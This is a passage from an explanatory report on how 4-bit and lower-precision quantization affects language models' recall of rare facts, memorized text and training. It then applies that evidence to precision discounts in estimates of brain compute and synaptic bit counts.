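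Sign noise did about as much harm as rounding, so the signs no longer mattered. Gaussian noise did much more harm than rounding in Llama and slightly more in Qwen. It has the same overall power as the rounding error but distributes it differently over the individual values, and the distribution from rounding happens to preserve more facts. With only two models, it is unclear how general the difference is.

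Rounding is therefore worse than noise when a few large values make the step so coarse that most of the others are rounded to zero. After a rotation evens out the values, rounding damages copying about as much as Gaussian noise does, and it damages stored facts less. In Llama, all these disturbances do the most damage to less widely known facts. This suggests that rare facts are sensitive to imprecision in general, not just to one rounding rule.

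### How much of the loss better rounding avoids

Qwen3-1.7B lost 23.0 points on TriviaQA with unrotated 6-bit activations, but only 5.9 points with rotated 4-bit activations.

An incomplete rotation can leave much of the accuracy loss in place. One type of layer in Qwen3-4B has 9,728 inputs, and QuaRot has no ready-made rotation of that width. The layer can instead be rotated as 19 separate blocks of 512 values, but this spreads a large value only across its own block. Sathyanarayanan and Xu built a full-width rotation, which cut the average TriviaQA loss from 11.2 points to 6.0 over three random versions. The same change reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss from 3.8 points to 1.8, but made no clear difference to Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose values were already fairly even after the block rotation.

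Qwen2.5-7B was the largest model tested on closed-book questions, and it had the smallest loss. The researchers also used a single step size for all of a token's values, while NVFP4 uses one for every 16 values, and they make no claim about such formats. Their results show that 4-bit activations can remove rare facts from small models, but the size of the loss may be different for large models in newer formats.

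### Memorized passages

Some passages appear so often in training that a model can reproduce them word for word. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested how much of this memory survives quantization, mainly to find out whether quantization protects private or copyrighted text. The study used the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and published lists of the 64-token passages each model had memorized. Sasi gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted a success only if it produced the next 32 exactly.

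| Model | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit NF4 | Share kept under NF4 | Perplexity rise under NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 75.6% | 73.4% | 29.4% | 39% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M | 83.4% | 81.0% | 22.8% | 27% | 73% |
| Pythia-1B | 83.0% | 82.6% | 59.6% | 72% | 4% |

At 8 bits almost nothing changed. At 4 bits, verbatim memory faded faster than general ability by Sasi's measure, which is

selectivity = log m / log c

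where m is the share of memorized passages that survive and c is the original perplexity divided by the quantized one. A value above 1 means that memory fades faster. For the largest model under NF4 it is log 0.718 / log 0.959, or about 8. Plain 4-bit rounding gave 5.4, so the effect is not specific to NF4.

Much of that ratio comes from the length of the passages. Exact reproduction requires 32 correct tokens in a row, so at a 99% success rate per token, about 72% of passages survive (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). If Sasi had asked for only four tokens, each with the same independent chance of success, the selectivity would have been about 1. The result still shows that a 4% rise in perplexity can accompany the loss of more than a quarter of memorized passages, but not that the weights that store them are eight times as fragile as the rest.

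Sasi concludes that larger models keep more of their memorized text. The 1-billion-parameter model kept the most, but the smallest model kept more than the middle one, and three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Verbatim memory is also an imperfect guide to rare facts, because models are more likely to memorize text that appeared many times in training.

### Where factual recall weakens

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, tested larger models and rounded only the weights. They used 9,696 short prompts about 26 kinds of relation, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, and compared copies made with GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes. The table gives the percentage of prompts completed correctly:

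| Model | Original | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 63.0–63.2 | 60.1–60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1 | 73.0–73.1 | 70.3–70.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.6 | 77.0 | 71.4–72.2 |

(The 4-bit range for Qwen2.5-14B leaves out a GPTQ copy that scored 25.2. The other copies did so much better that this one was probably faulty. The results label Llama's GPTQ copy as 8-bit, but the paper's list of models gives it as 4-bit, so the table counts it there.)

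At 4 bits, the Qwen models lose about 3 points and Llama loses 5 to 6, or 3% to 8% of their original scores. These losses are smaller than those Sathyanarayanan and Xu found, as expected with larger models and 16-bit activations. Wang and colleagues call the damage modest.

The losses varied by type of fact. Qwen2.5-7B named every capital correctly at all precisions, but its accuracy on people's mothers fell from 39% to between 32% and 34%, and on their fathers from 45% to between 39% and 41%. The researchers observe that relations the original model had not fully learned tended to lose the most accuracy. This fits the idea that weakly stored facts are lost first, although there are exceptions, such as which university a person attended, where accuracy started at only 47% and barely changed.

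To find where recall weakened inside the network, the researchers scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer. They took the 300 highest-scoring neurons in the original model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and are often thought to store facts. Then they counted how many neurons in each quantized copy scored at least as high as the lowest of these 300. The quantized copies had fewer such neurons, and the drop was largest in the last layers.

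The location of the loss differs between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, contributions to the right answer fell most in the final two layers. In Llama-3-8B, they fell in the middle and later layers and rose in the last ones. The analysis covers only four relations, chosen because accuracy on them had dropped noticeably. A model that gives the right answer a lower probability must have weaker contributions to it somewhere, so these measurements show where the loss occurs, but not why rounding caused it.

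Wang and colleagues also tested questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The model must first identify the singer and then recall his mother. Under AWQ, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the first step fell from 35.2% to 24.7%, a relative loss of 30%. Its accuracy on the full question fell from 24.7% to 21.8%.

Other results from this test look unreliable. The original Llama-3-8B answered 4.5% of the two-step questions, while its AWQ copy answered 19.6%. Rounding is very unlikely to have quadrupled the model's knowledge, so a difference in answer format or scoring more plausibly explains the gap. For each of the two Qwen models, the 4-bit and 8-bit bitsandbytes copies also have identical scores to two decimal places. These figures only weakly support the paper's suggestion that quantization sometimes improves recall.

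### Famous and obscure people

One test in the long-input study by Mekala and colleagues seems to contradict the finding about rare facts. The same five models wrote biographies of 100 people, grouped by how often each appears in Wikipedia. An automatic system extracted the factual claims from each biography and checked them against search results. The score rewards both accuracy and making enough claims.

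The 8-bit copies matched the originals. The 4-bit copies lost 1.3 points with AWQ, 1.9 with GPTQ and 2.1 with NF4, and only the NF4 loss was statistically significant. The largest drop for any group was 3.7 points, for the most frequently mentioned people.

The researchers point to a floor effect, in which the original models already scored so poorly on obscure people that their scores had little room to fall. Rare facts can therefore be more fragile even when scores fall further for famous people. Suppose a model knows 60% of the tested facts about famous people and 5% of those about obscure ones. If rounding removes a twentieth of the known facts about famous people and two fifths of those about obscure people, the scores fall by 3 points and 2 points respectively, even though the obscure facts were eight times as likely to be lost. Sathyanarayanan and Xu avoided this problem by counting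 losses only among questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Refusals also account for most of the decline. A reply with no checkable claim scores zero, and the share of such replies from Llama-3.1-70B rose from 29% at 16 bits to 52% under NF4. A model that refuses to write about someone may still contain many facts about them. A model can also leave out details it can no longer recall when it writes freely, but not when it answers a direct question. The biography test is therefore good evidence that 4-bit models with up to 72 billion parameters remain about as factual in ordinary writing, but weak evidence of how many obscure facts they have lost.

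### Facts stored in 2 bits

The strongest evidence that factual knowledge can survive at very low precision comes from some newer models that store part of their knowledge in large lookup tables. These models fetch a few rows for each short sequence of tokens. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) compressed the tables to about 2.1 bits per number, including the scales, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Their method searches for a sequence of codes that fits the whole row well, rather than rounding each number separately. It then rescales the row to its original length.

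The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of closed-book questions that *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced specifically to include obscure subjects:

| Model | Original table | 2-bit table | No table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 | 43.7 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 | 36.4 | 26.6 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 | 26.1 | 11.8 |

Removing the tables lowers scores by 10 to 23 points, so they clearly matter for these questions. Compressing them to 2 bits lowers scores by at most half a point. This result concerns storage, not arithmetic, and applies to a part of the network designed for lookup. Ordinary weights may tolerate less compression.

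Losses appear at 1 bit and depend partly on how popular the subject is. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) divided 14,267 PopQA questions into four equal groups by the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In both models tested, the most popular group lost the least. But the loss did not grow steadily with obscurity in the Qwen model, where the rarest group lost 3.0 points and one of the middle groups lost 3.7. Page views measure popularity more directly than a count of how many other models know a fact, and they show a less regular pattern.

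### Deleted or out of reach

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using 13 unquantized models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the article, in several wordings and in both directions.

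The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without written reasoning. They stored obscure facts only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Quantization could therefore make rare facts harder to reach without erasing them. Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe the losses they found as removed knowledge, partly because closed-book scores did not improve when they kept the attention heads most involved in lookup at 8 bits. That rules out one simple repair, but they did not reword the questions, supply the original context or let the models reason first. If a quantized model could still answer under those conditions, the fact would still be stored after rounding,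 and more computation when answering could recover part of the loss.

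## Experiments that train models in low precision

Much of the damage from rounding a finished model comes from removing bits the model had learned to use. In the most direct comparison, small language models kept at most a tenth of their stored facts when researchers rounded their weights to 4 bits after training, while models trained with 4-bit weights from the start kept 58% to 71%. However, a model trained in low precision needs more repetitions to learn a rare fact. Several companies have still released highly capable models that store most of their weights in 4 bits, and the best-documented one loses little on agent tasks, long documents or factual questions. Training such models still relies on more bits for some layers and for the small changes each step makes to the weights.

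### Removing bits or learning without them

If rounding a finished model causes a large loss of capability, the task may need more bits, or the model may have spread what it learned over all the available bits because nothing in training discouraged it. A brain never goes through this kind of rounding, since it learns with whatever precision its synapses have. For estimating brain compute, the fairer comparison is between a network that learned with few bits and one of the same size that learned with many.

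Quantization-aware training keeps a *master copy* of every weight in higher precision. Each training step rounds the master copy, runs the model with the rounded weights, calculates how each weight should change, and applies the change to the master copy. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.10 and a master weight is 0.32, so the model uses 0.30. If each training step adds 0.004, the master weight passes 0.35 after eight steps, and the model starts using 0.40. Without a master copy, plain rounding would turn 0.304 back into 0.30 at every step, and the weight would never change.

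In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared rounding after training with rounding during it. They trained models of up to 50 million parameters on invented biographies of up to 2 million people, each with six random attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They drew every attribute from a list of known length, so they could calculate how much a model had learned. For example, a birth month drawn from 12 carries log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits of information. A model that gives the right month a probability of one half still lacks 1 bit, so it has learned 2.58. Adding this up over all names and attributes and dividing by the number of parameters gives the *stored bits per parameter*. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who devised the measure, had found about 2 bits per parameter in 16-bit models.

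The table shows the results for a 25-million-parameter model, as a percentage of the 1.72 bits per parameter that the 16-bit version stored. Ternary weights take only three values (−1, 0 and 1, times a scale), or 1.58 bits each. The last two columns differ in how the learning rate changes during training.

| Weights | Rounded after training | Trained with rounding, usual schedule | Trained with rounding, short cooldown |
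|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 97–99% | 93% | 98% |
| 4-bit | 7–10% | 58% | 71% |
| 3-bit | 0% | 32% | 52% |
| Ternary | 0% | 9% | 24% |

At 4 bits, training a model with the rounding in place avoids most of the loss caused by rounding it after training. The difference is probably near its largest in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's experiment, because they gave every model more facts than it could hold, which left a finished 16-bit model with no spare capacity. The much larger models that Wang and colleagues tested lost only 3% to 8% of their factual answers with 4-bit weights.

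Training a model with rounded weights does not remove the whole loss. In this experiment, a 4-bit weight stores at most 1.23 bits of fact, compared with 1.72 for a 16-bit weight. The 4-bit weight stores more fact per bit of memory (0.31 bits against 0.11), but a precision discount depends on the loss per weight.

### A collapse that depends on the training schedule

Ternary models seem to do worse the larger they are. Under the usual schedule, the share of facts they kept fell steadily with size, while perplexity rose much less:

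| Parameters | Facts kept by the ternary model | Perplexity relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 36% | 1.39× |
| 10 million | 24% | 1.41× |
| 25 million | 9% | 1.58× |
| 50 million | 6% | 2.88× |

(The paper's abstract gives a rise in perplexity of 1.4 to 1.6 times, which leaves out the largest model.)

A simple shortage of bits can't explain the decline with size, because the number of facts grew in proportion to the number of weights. Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured the two larger models throughout training and found that the models first stored many more facts and then appeared to lose most of them.

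They traced the collapse to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The usual schedule lowers the rate gradually from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that. To find which rates caused collapse, the researchers continued training ternary models that had not collapsed, this time at fixed rates. All eight runs at rates between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ collapsed. Under the usual schedule, the rate is in or just below this range for about 230 of the 1,000 passes through the biographies. Keeping the rate at its peak and lowering it only in the last tenth of training reduces that to about 23 passes. With this short cooldown, ternary models with 10, 25 and 50 million parameters kept 26%, 24% and 25% of the facts, so the share kept no longer fell with size.

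One of the three largest 16-bit models failed in a similar way, so low precision probably makes a general instability more likely rather than creating a new one.

The collapse also destroyed fewer facts than the 6% figure suggests. Birth months were random, and neither the ternary models nor 16-bit models of the same size learned to predict them. As a ternary model collapsed, the output weights for the twelve months kept growing until the model predicted wrong months with extreme confidence. In all 11 collapsed models the researchers examined in detail, predictions of names, cities and other attributes had hardly changed. But the score adds all the attributes together, so the penalty for the months cancelled the credit for facts the model retained. The collapse did not occur when the researchers removed the months from the biographies or made them predictable from the first name.

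A different estimate, based on how well the model compresses the biographies, puts the share kept by the 25-million-parameter model at 19% under the usual schedule and 22% with the short cooldown. By that measure, the schedule matters much less because the collapse was smaller to begin with. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much of the measured collapse is lost knowledge. They also can't explain why ternary models store only about a quarter as much as 16-bit models even when nothing collapses. That gap is better evidence than the collapse that such coarse weights reduce how much a model can store.

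### Learning rare facts with 4-bit arithmetic

Paudel and Sheshappanavar rounded only the weights, but Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, also rounded the activations and the *gradients*, which determine how each weight changes. Nearly all the large multiplications in their models therefore used 4-bit numbers, both when the models made predictions and when they learned from them.

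Lu and Zhang also used invented biographies, but varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. They trained some models only on biographies and others on biographies scattered through a billion tokens of web text. After training, they prompted each model with the start of a sentence from a biography and checked whether it continued with the right fact.

Their main measure, the *exposure multiplier*, is the factor by which a low-precision model needs more repetitions to learn a fact. If a 16-bit model recalls half of the facts it has seen 16 times, and a 4-bit model needs 21 repetitions to do as well, the multiplier at that level is 21/16, or about 1.3. To get a single number, Lu and Zhang compared the models at recall levels ℓ from 20% to 80% and computed

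m = 2^(average of Δ), where Δ = log₂(repetitions needed in low precision) − log₂(repetitions needed at 16 bits).

The table gives results for their main model, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column compares each low-precision model with a 16-bit model at the point in its training when it had the same *validation loss*, the average negative log-probability per token on held-out text.

| Arithmetic | Training text | Same amount of training | Same validation loss |
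|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | Biographies | 1.11 (1.00–1.22) | 1.11 (0.96–1.28) |
| NVFP4 | Biographies | 1.32 (1.16–1.50) | 1.25 (1.13–1.38) |
| MXFP4 | Biographies | 1.61 (1.38–1.88) | 1.41 (1.22–1.64) |
| NVFP4 | Web text and biographies | 1.52 (1.35–1.71) | 1.22 (1.10–1.36) |

After the same amount of training, the NVFP4 models' validation loss was only about 0.5% higher on biographies and 2% higher on web text. When Lu and Zhang ran the trained NVFP4 models with 16-bit arithmetic, the multipliers fell to 1.26 and 1.30, so part of the shortfall in recall arises when the model answers rather than when it learns.

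Training in low precision delays the learning of facts, but enough repetition makes up for the delay. In the experiment that used only biographies, the NVFP4 model ended within 1 percentage point of the 16-bit model on facts it had seen 32 times or more. On facts it had seen two to four times, it was 11 to 12 points behind.

Like perplexity, validation loss barely reflects this, because frequent facts dominate the average. The biographies cover nine equal groups of people. Each person appears once in the first group, twice in the second, and so on, doubling up to 256 times in the ninth. The two most frequent groups therefore account for three quarters of the biographies in the training text, and both models predict the facts about those people well. NVFP4 raised the loss on the facts by 0.32 nats when every fact counts equally, but by only 0.04 when facts are weighted by frequency. The stock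 phrases repeated in every biography dilute the rise further. In the web-text experiment, validation loss reflects the damage even less, because the validation text contained none of the biographies.

### How rounding slows learning

Rounding adds errors to the gradients, and the training algorithm turns these errors into slower learning. Adam, the standard algorithm, divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of its gradient, √v, where v is the average squared gradient. If rounding adds random errors whose average square is s², Adam divides by √(v + s²) instead, so each repetition of a fact moves the weight less by a factor of

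√(1 + s²/v).

If the errors were as large as the gradients, s² would equal v and each repetition would count for 1/√2 (about 71%) as much as a normal one. The errors also make the updates noisier, so a larger share of each step moves the weight in a useless direction.

Lu and Zhang tested this account by rounding only the gradient calculations and leaving the rest at 16 bits. Models then needed 1.13 times as many repetitions, although their validation loss rose by just 0.1%. With random noise of the same size and pattern, they needed 1.11 times as many.

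They then separated the effect of smaller steps from that of noisier updates. With random noise twice as large as NVFP4's errors, the multiplier was 1.33. It was 1.10 when the noise affected only the number that Adam divides by. Noisier updates therefore accounted for about two thirds of the multiplier (on a logarithmic scale). Raising the learning rate, which would compensate for smaller steps but not for noise, did not change NVFP4's multiplier. These proportions may not hold for actual 4-bit training, where the errors are partly systematic.

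Improved training recipes closed more of the gap in validation loss than of the gap in recall. In the biography experiment, a version of Nvidia's published NVFP4 recipe removed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the extra repetitions, leaving a repetition multiplier of 1.17. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic for the last fifth of training did not restore recall of facts the model had seen before the switch. Recall of facts that first appeared after the switch still showed about half of the shortfall, so 4-bit training seems to slow the model's learning for some time afterwards.

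Both training studies use artificial facts and small models, with at most about 100 million parameters. Lu and Zhang also emulated 4-bit arithmetic, rounding the numbers to 4 bits and then multiplying them in 32-bit precision, and trained on at most a billion tokens. The multiplier could be larger or smaller at production scale. For their largest model, at equal loss, the multiplier grew from 1.05 to 1.22 as the training text per parameter increased, but the number of facts to learn also grew.

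### Capable models with 4-bit weights

Large released models provide evidence at a much larger scale, though their makers rarely publish a comparison with an otherwise identical 16-bit model. Most of these models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The experts hold most of the model's weights, so rounding their weights saves the most memory.

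OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for two open models from August 2025, says that OpenAI post-trained them with their expert weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. A copy of the release notes hosted by OneThingAI adds that OpenAI ran all its evaluations with the same 4-bit weights.

Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* notes that quantization often causes "substantial performance drops" in such models because their outputs are so long. Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training during post-training, with 4-bit integers for the expert weights, which roughly doubled generation speed. According to NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, the 4-bit model scored 99.1% on the 2025 AIME problems when it could run Python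 code, and 44.9% with tools on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. Moonshot reports every result at 4 bits, so there is no higher-precision score to show how much capability the model lost.

Kimi K3 is stronger evidence, because its 4-bit expert weights were compatible with nearly the best performance available in mid-2026, including on long agent tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists MXFP4 weights, 8-bit activations, quantization-aware training and inputs of up to a million tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent completes tasks in a computer's command line, it scored 88.3%, against 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-Marathon, a test of software engineering, it scored 42.0%, against 35.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These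 are Moonshot's own figures, as reported in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 fourth of 580 models, with 57.1 points on its index against 59.9 for the leader.

These releases differ in how much of the arithmetic is low-precision:

| Model | Format of the expert weights | Activations in the experts |
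|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | MXFP4 | 16-bit |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4-bit integers | Not quantized |
| Kimi K3 | MXFP4 | 8-bit |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | MXFP4 | 8-bit |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips | NVFP4 | 4-bit |

*VR-SparseQuant* (2026), which describes the DeepSeek format, also tested the DeepSeek model with 4-bit activations. This version scored higher than the released one on two of four tests, both of which involve calling tools.

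### A 4-bit model beside its 16-bit original

Nvidia has published the most useful comparison, because it released Nemotron 3 Ultra in both 16-bit and 4-bit versions and ran both through the same tests. The model has 550 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports these scores:

| Test | What it involves | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 56.4 | 53.9 |
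| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | Repairing software | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| TauBench V3 | Conversations with tool use | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| BrowseComp | Research on the web | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| AA-LCR | Questions about long documents | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 24.1 | 24.6 |

The 4-bit version lost an average of 0.6 points across all eight agent tests in the comparison, three of which are not in the table. It lost more on Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp, but other agent scores rose by more than a point, so some of the differences are probably noise. The score for avoiding made-up answers fell from 78.7 to 75.5, though factual accuracy did not fall.

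Nvidia also measured the length of the answers on five of the tests. With 4-bit weights and activations in the experts, the model wrote 4% to 9% more tokens than the original, and its largest loss in accuracy was 1.3 points.

The comparison does not capture every loss that low precision might have caused, because the 16-bit version was also trained with 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia used NVFP4 for most multiplications throughout pretraining, the main stage of training, on 20 trillion tokens. It then post-trained the model and applied post-training quantization to produce the 4-bit release. Both versions would lack any rare facts that the model failed to learn in pretraining.

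To estimate how much 4-bit pretraining raises loss, Nvidia switched copies of the model to 16-bit arithmetic at three points and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. On average, their loss was less than 0.4% below the 4-bit model's. This is strong evidence that 4-bit pretraining works at scale, judged by loss, the usual measure. But we can infer little from it about recall of rare facts, because in Lu and Zhang's experiments a late switch to 16 bits reduced the gap in loss more than the gap in recall.

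### What stays in higher precision

The term "4-bit model" only loosely describes all these releases. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of rounding methods, finds that the leading mixture-of-experts releases rely on separate step sizes for small groups of weights and on keeping sensitive parts in higher precision.

In gpt-oss, those parts take up little storage but account for a substantial share of the computation. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* lists 16 bits for every weight outside the experts. In the larger model, the experts hold 98% of the 117 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's published breakdown. But each token passes through only a few experts and uses about 5.1 billion parameters in all, of which the 16-bit attention and output layers supply roughly 1.5 billion, or 30%.

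Nemotron 3 Ultra's 4-bit version averages 5.03 bits per weight because it keeps its attention, embedding and output layers at 16 bits, and uses 8 bits for the layers that maintain a running state and for the experts that every token passes through. Nvidia's engineers chose this level after testing an unfinished version of the model at averages from 4.85 to 7.19 bits. Scores on science, coding and factual knowledge hardly changed across this range. The only clear loss was on questions about long documents, where the model scored 62.3 at 4.85 bits, 64.7 at 5.03 and no more than 65.0 above that. A few well-placed 8-bit layers recovered the difference. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model in the same family, which kept a median of 99.8% of its 16-bit accuracy with most of its layers in 4 bits.

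Training a model needs more precision than running it. Lu and Zhang kept 32-bit master copies of the weights in every experiment, including those with 4-bit multiplication. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes sending the experts' gradients between chips in 16 bits but adding them in 32, because low-precision addition would let errors accumulate.

Nvidia tried to save time while pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra by storing the running total of the output layer's gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to rise, and the engineers traced the failure to this change. Some of the gradients came from extra predictions of later tokens, which Nvidia had scaled down to a twentieth of their normal weight. The 16-bit format has only 7 mantissa bits, so adding a number several hundred times smaller than the total leaves the total unchanged, and these small contributions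 were lost. Training became stable again when the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and restored the 32-bit total. A second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens, had no clear cause, and switching the whole model to 16-bit arithmetic did not fix it.

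## What the evidence does to the discount on brain estimates

Hidden losses could make a precision discount two to four times too large if an operation needs 8 bits when test scores suggest 4. This correction is small compared with the range of an estimate like Carlsmith's, which runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. None of the published estimates by Carlsmith, Byrnes or Cannell calculates a discount from the scores of quantized networks, though readers can infer one from their work.

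### Who adjusts for precision

Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ "8-bit" FLOP/s for the signals passing through synapses. He does not reduce the count for the lower precision, and he drops the "8-bit" label for the rest of his report. His figure of 10¹⁵ is therefore arguably a count of 8-bit operations already. Comparing it with a chip's 8-bit speed accounts for the lower precision, so reducing it further for 8 bits would count the same saving twice.

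Two older estimates in Carlsmith's review do use the number of bits to convert brain signals into computer operations, but one divides by it and the other multiplies. In 1996 Robert Freitas multiplied 10¹⁰ nerve cells by 1,000 synapses and 10 signals per second to get 10¹⁴ bits per second. He then divided by the 64-bit word size of contemporary supercomputers to get about 10¹² operations per second. With 8-bit words, the same method would have given eight times as many. In 1998 Nick Bostrom assumed 5 × 10¹⁶ signals per second and multiplied by "say, 5 bits" per signal to get about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Neither estimate relies on evidence about how much precision the brain's work requires.

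The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted mostly discussed the number of operations. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives a best guess of 10 to 100 operations for each signal through a synapse. He reasons that a synapse may adjust its effect according to recent signals, ion concentrations and other conditions, which could give it dozens of internal states. He would find thousands of operations per signal very strange. The notes give no figure for the bits in each operation.

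Byrnes reaches a low estimate mainly by reducing the number of operations. He compares multiplying two numbers on a laptop with simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. The simulation takes far more operations to get the same answer, and he thinks copying the brain synapse by synapse would be similarly wasteful. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he concludes that a retail gaming GPU will probably be enough for AGI.

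Quantization matters more to his estimate of memory, which compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. He bases this partly on a guess that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes with minor loss, or about 4.6 bits for each of its 175 billion parameters. If hidden losses meant that GPT-3 needed 8 bits per parameter, it would take up 175 gigabytes, and the part of his estimate scaled from GPT-3 would rise by a factor of 1.75. There would still be several hundred times as many synapses as bits.

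Cannell comes closest to the inference, since he uses deep-learning research to help set the precision of a synapse. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ "low-medium precision" multiply-and-add operations per second. A commenter objected that most synaptic signals are probably not correct multiplications at any precision, but noisier events that a multiplication only approximates. The commenter also said the brain might do the same work with many fewer neurons. Cannell replied that people rate a GPU by the operations it can perform, even when a badly written program wastes most of them, and that the brain should be rated the same way. He added that deep learning had moved from 32 bits to 16 and then 8 in pursuit of the brain's efficiency. The two disagreed about how many useful operations the brain performs, but neither argued that those operations were highly precise.

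### How many bits a synapse holds

The best-known measurement of synaptic precision comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), which used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny volume of rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016) explains that in some places one nerve cell's output fiber formed two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes indicates how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

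The paired synapses differed by about 8% on average, while the largest synapses in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. The team calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit in this range, which is equivalent to about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). If the sizes were spaced by equal ratios, each would be about 18% larger than the one before. The count depends on how reliably neighboring sizes must be told apart. Under the team's standard, which Carlsmith quotes, an ideal observer judges correctly 69% of the time whether a signal is above or below a threshold. A stricter standard would give fewer bits.

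*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower range of 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or about 4 to 10 distinguishable states. Spines are the small bumps on a nerve cell's branches where many synapses form. For spine volume in rat hippocampus, the paper gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits and attributes the difference from some earlier figures to the estimation method. Carlsmith's review also includes estimates as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse.

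These figures describe what a synapse stores, and a single signal is much less precise. According to the Salk Institute, a signal typically activates the receiving cell only 10% to 20% of the time. If each signal gets through with probability r, the average effect of n signals has a relative error of

√((1 − r) / (r·n)).

Reducing that error to 8% takes about 1,400 signals when r is 0.1 and about 600 when r is 0.2. The team's own model gave similar numbers, from a couple of hundred signals for the largest synapses to about 1,500 for the smallest. In language-model terms, the 4.7-bit figure is therefore evidence about the precision of weights, not of each multiplication.

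Counting a synapse's possible states to get its bits also gives only an upper bound on how much a network of synapses can remember, as *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out. An observer who could inspect every synapse directly would reach that bound, but a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of nerve cells.

*Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* finds that the value of an extra bit of synaptic precision depends on how many synapses there are. With few synapses, the information each one stores is about the same however many strength levels it has, but with many synapses it grows in proportion to the number of levels. One more bit then doubles both the levels and the information stored per synapse. The analysis went up to about 8 levels, or 3 bits.

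A synapse's size may also not reflect everything it needs for learning. Carlsmith describes models in which each synapse has internal variables that do not immediately affect its strength. In one model, by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, these variables change at different speeds, which may let a network learn new things without overwriting old ones. The variables play a role similar to the high-precision master copy in quantization-aware training. If real synapses work this way, the brain may learn with more precision than the sizes of its synapses indicate.

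Even so, the measurements give an independent reason to think that the brain uses fewer than 8 bits per synapse, and Carlsmith gives the same reason. Hidden losses in language models weaken the additional support that quantized networks seemed to provide, but they do not weaken this reason.

### Operations, bits and cost

The cost of matching a brain estimate depends on three quantities that discussions of precision often run together:

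cost = N · c(b)

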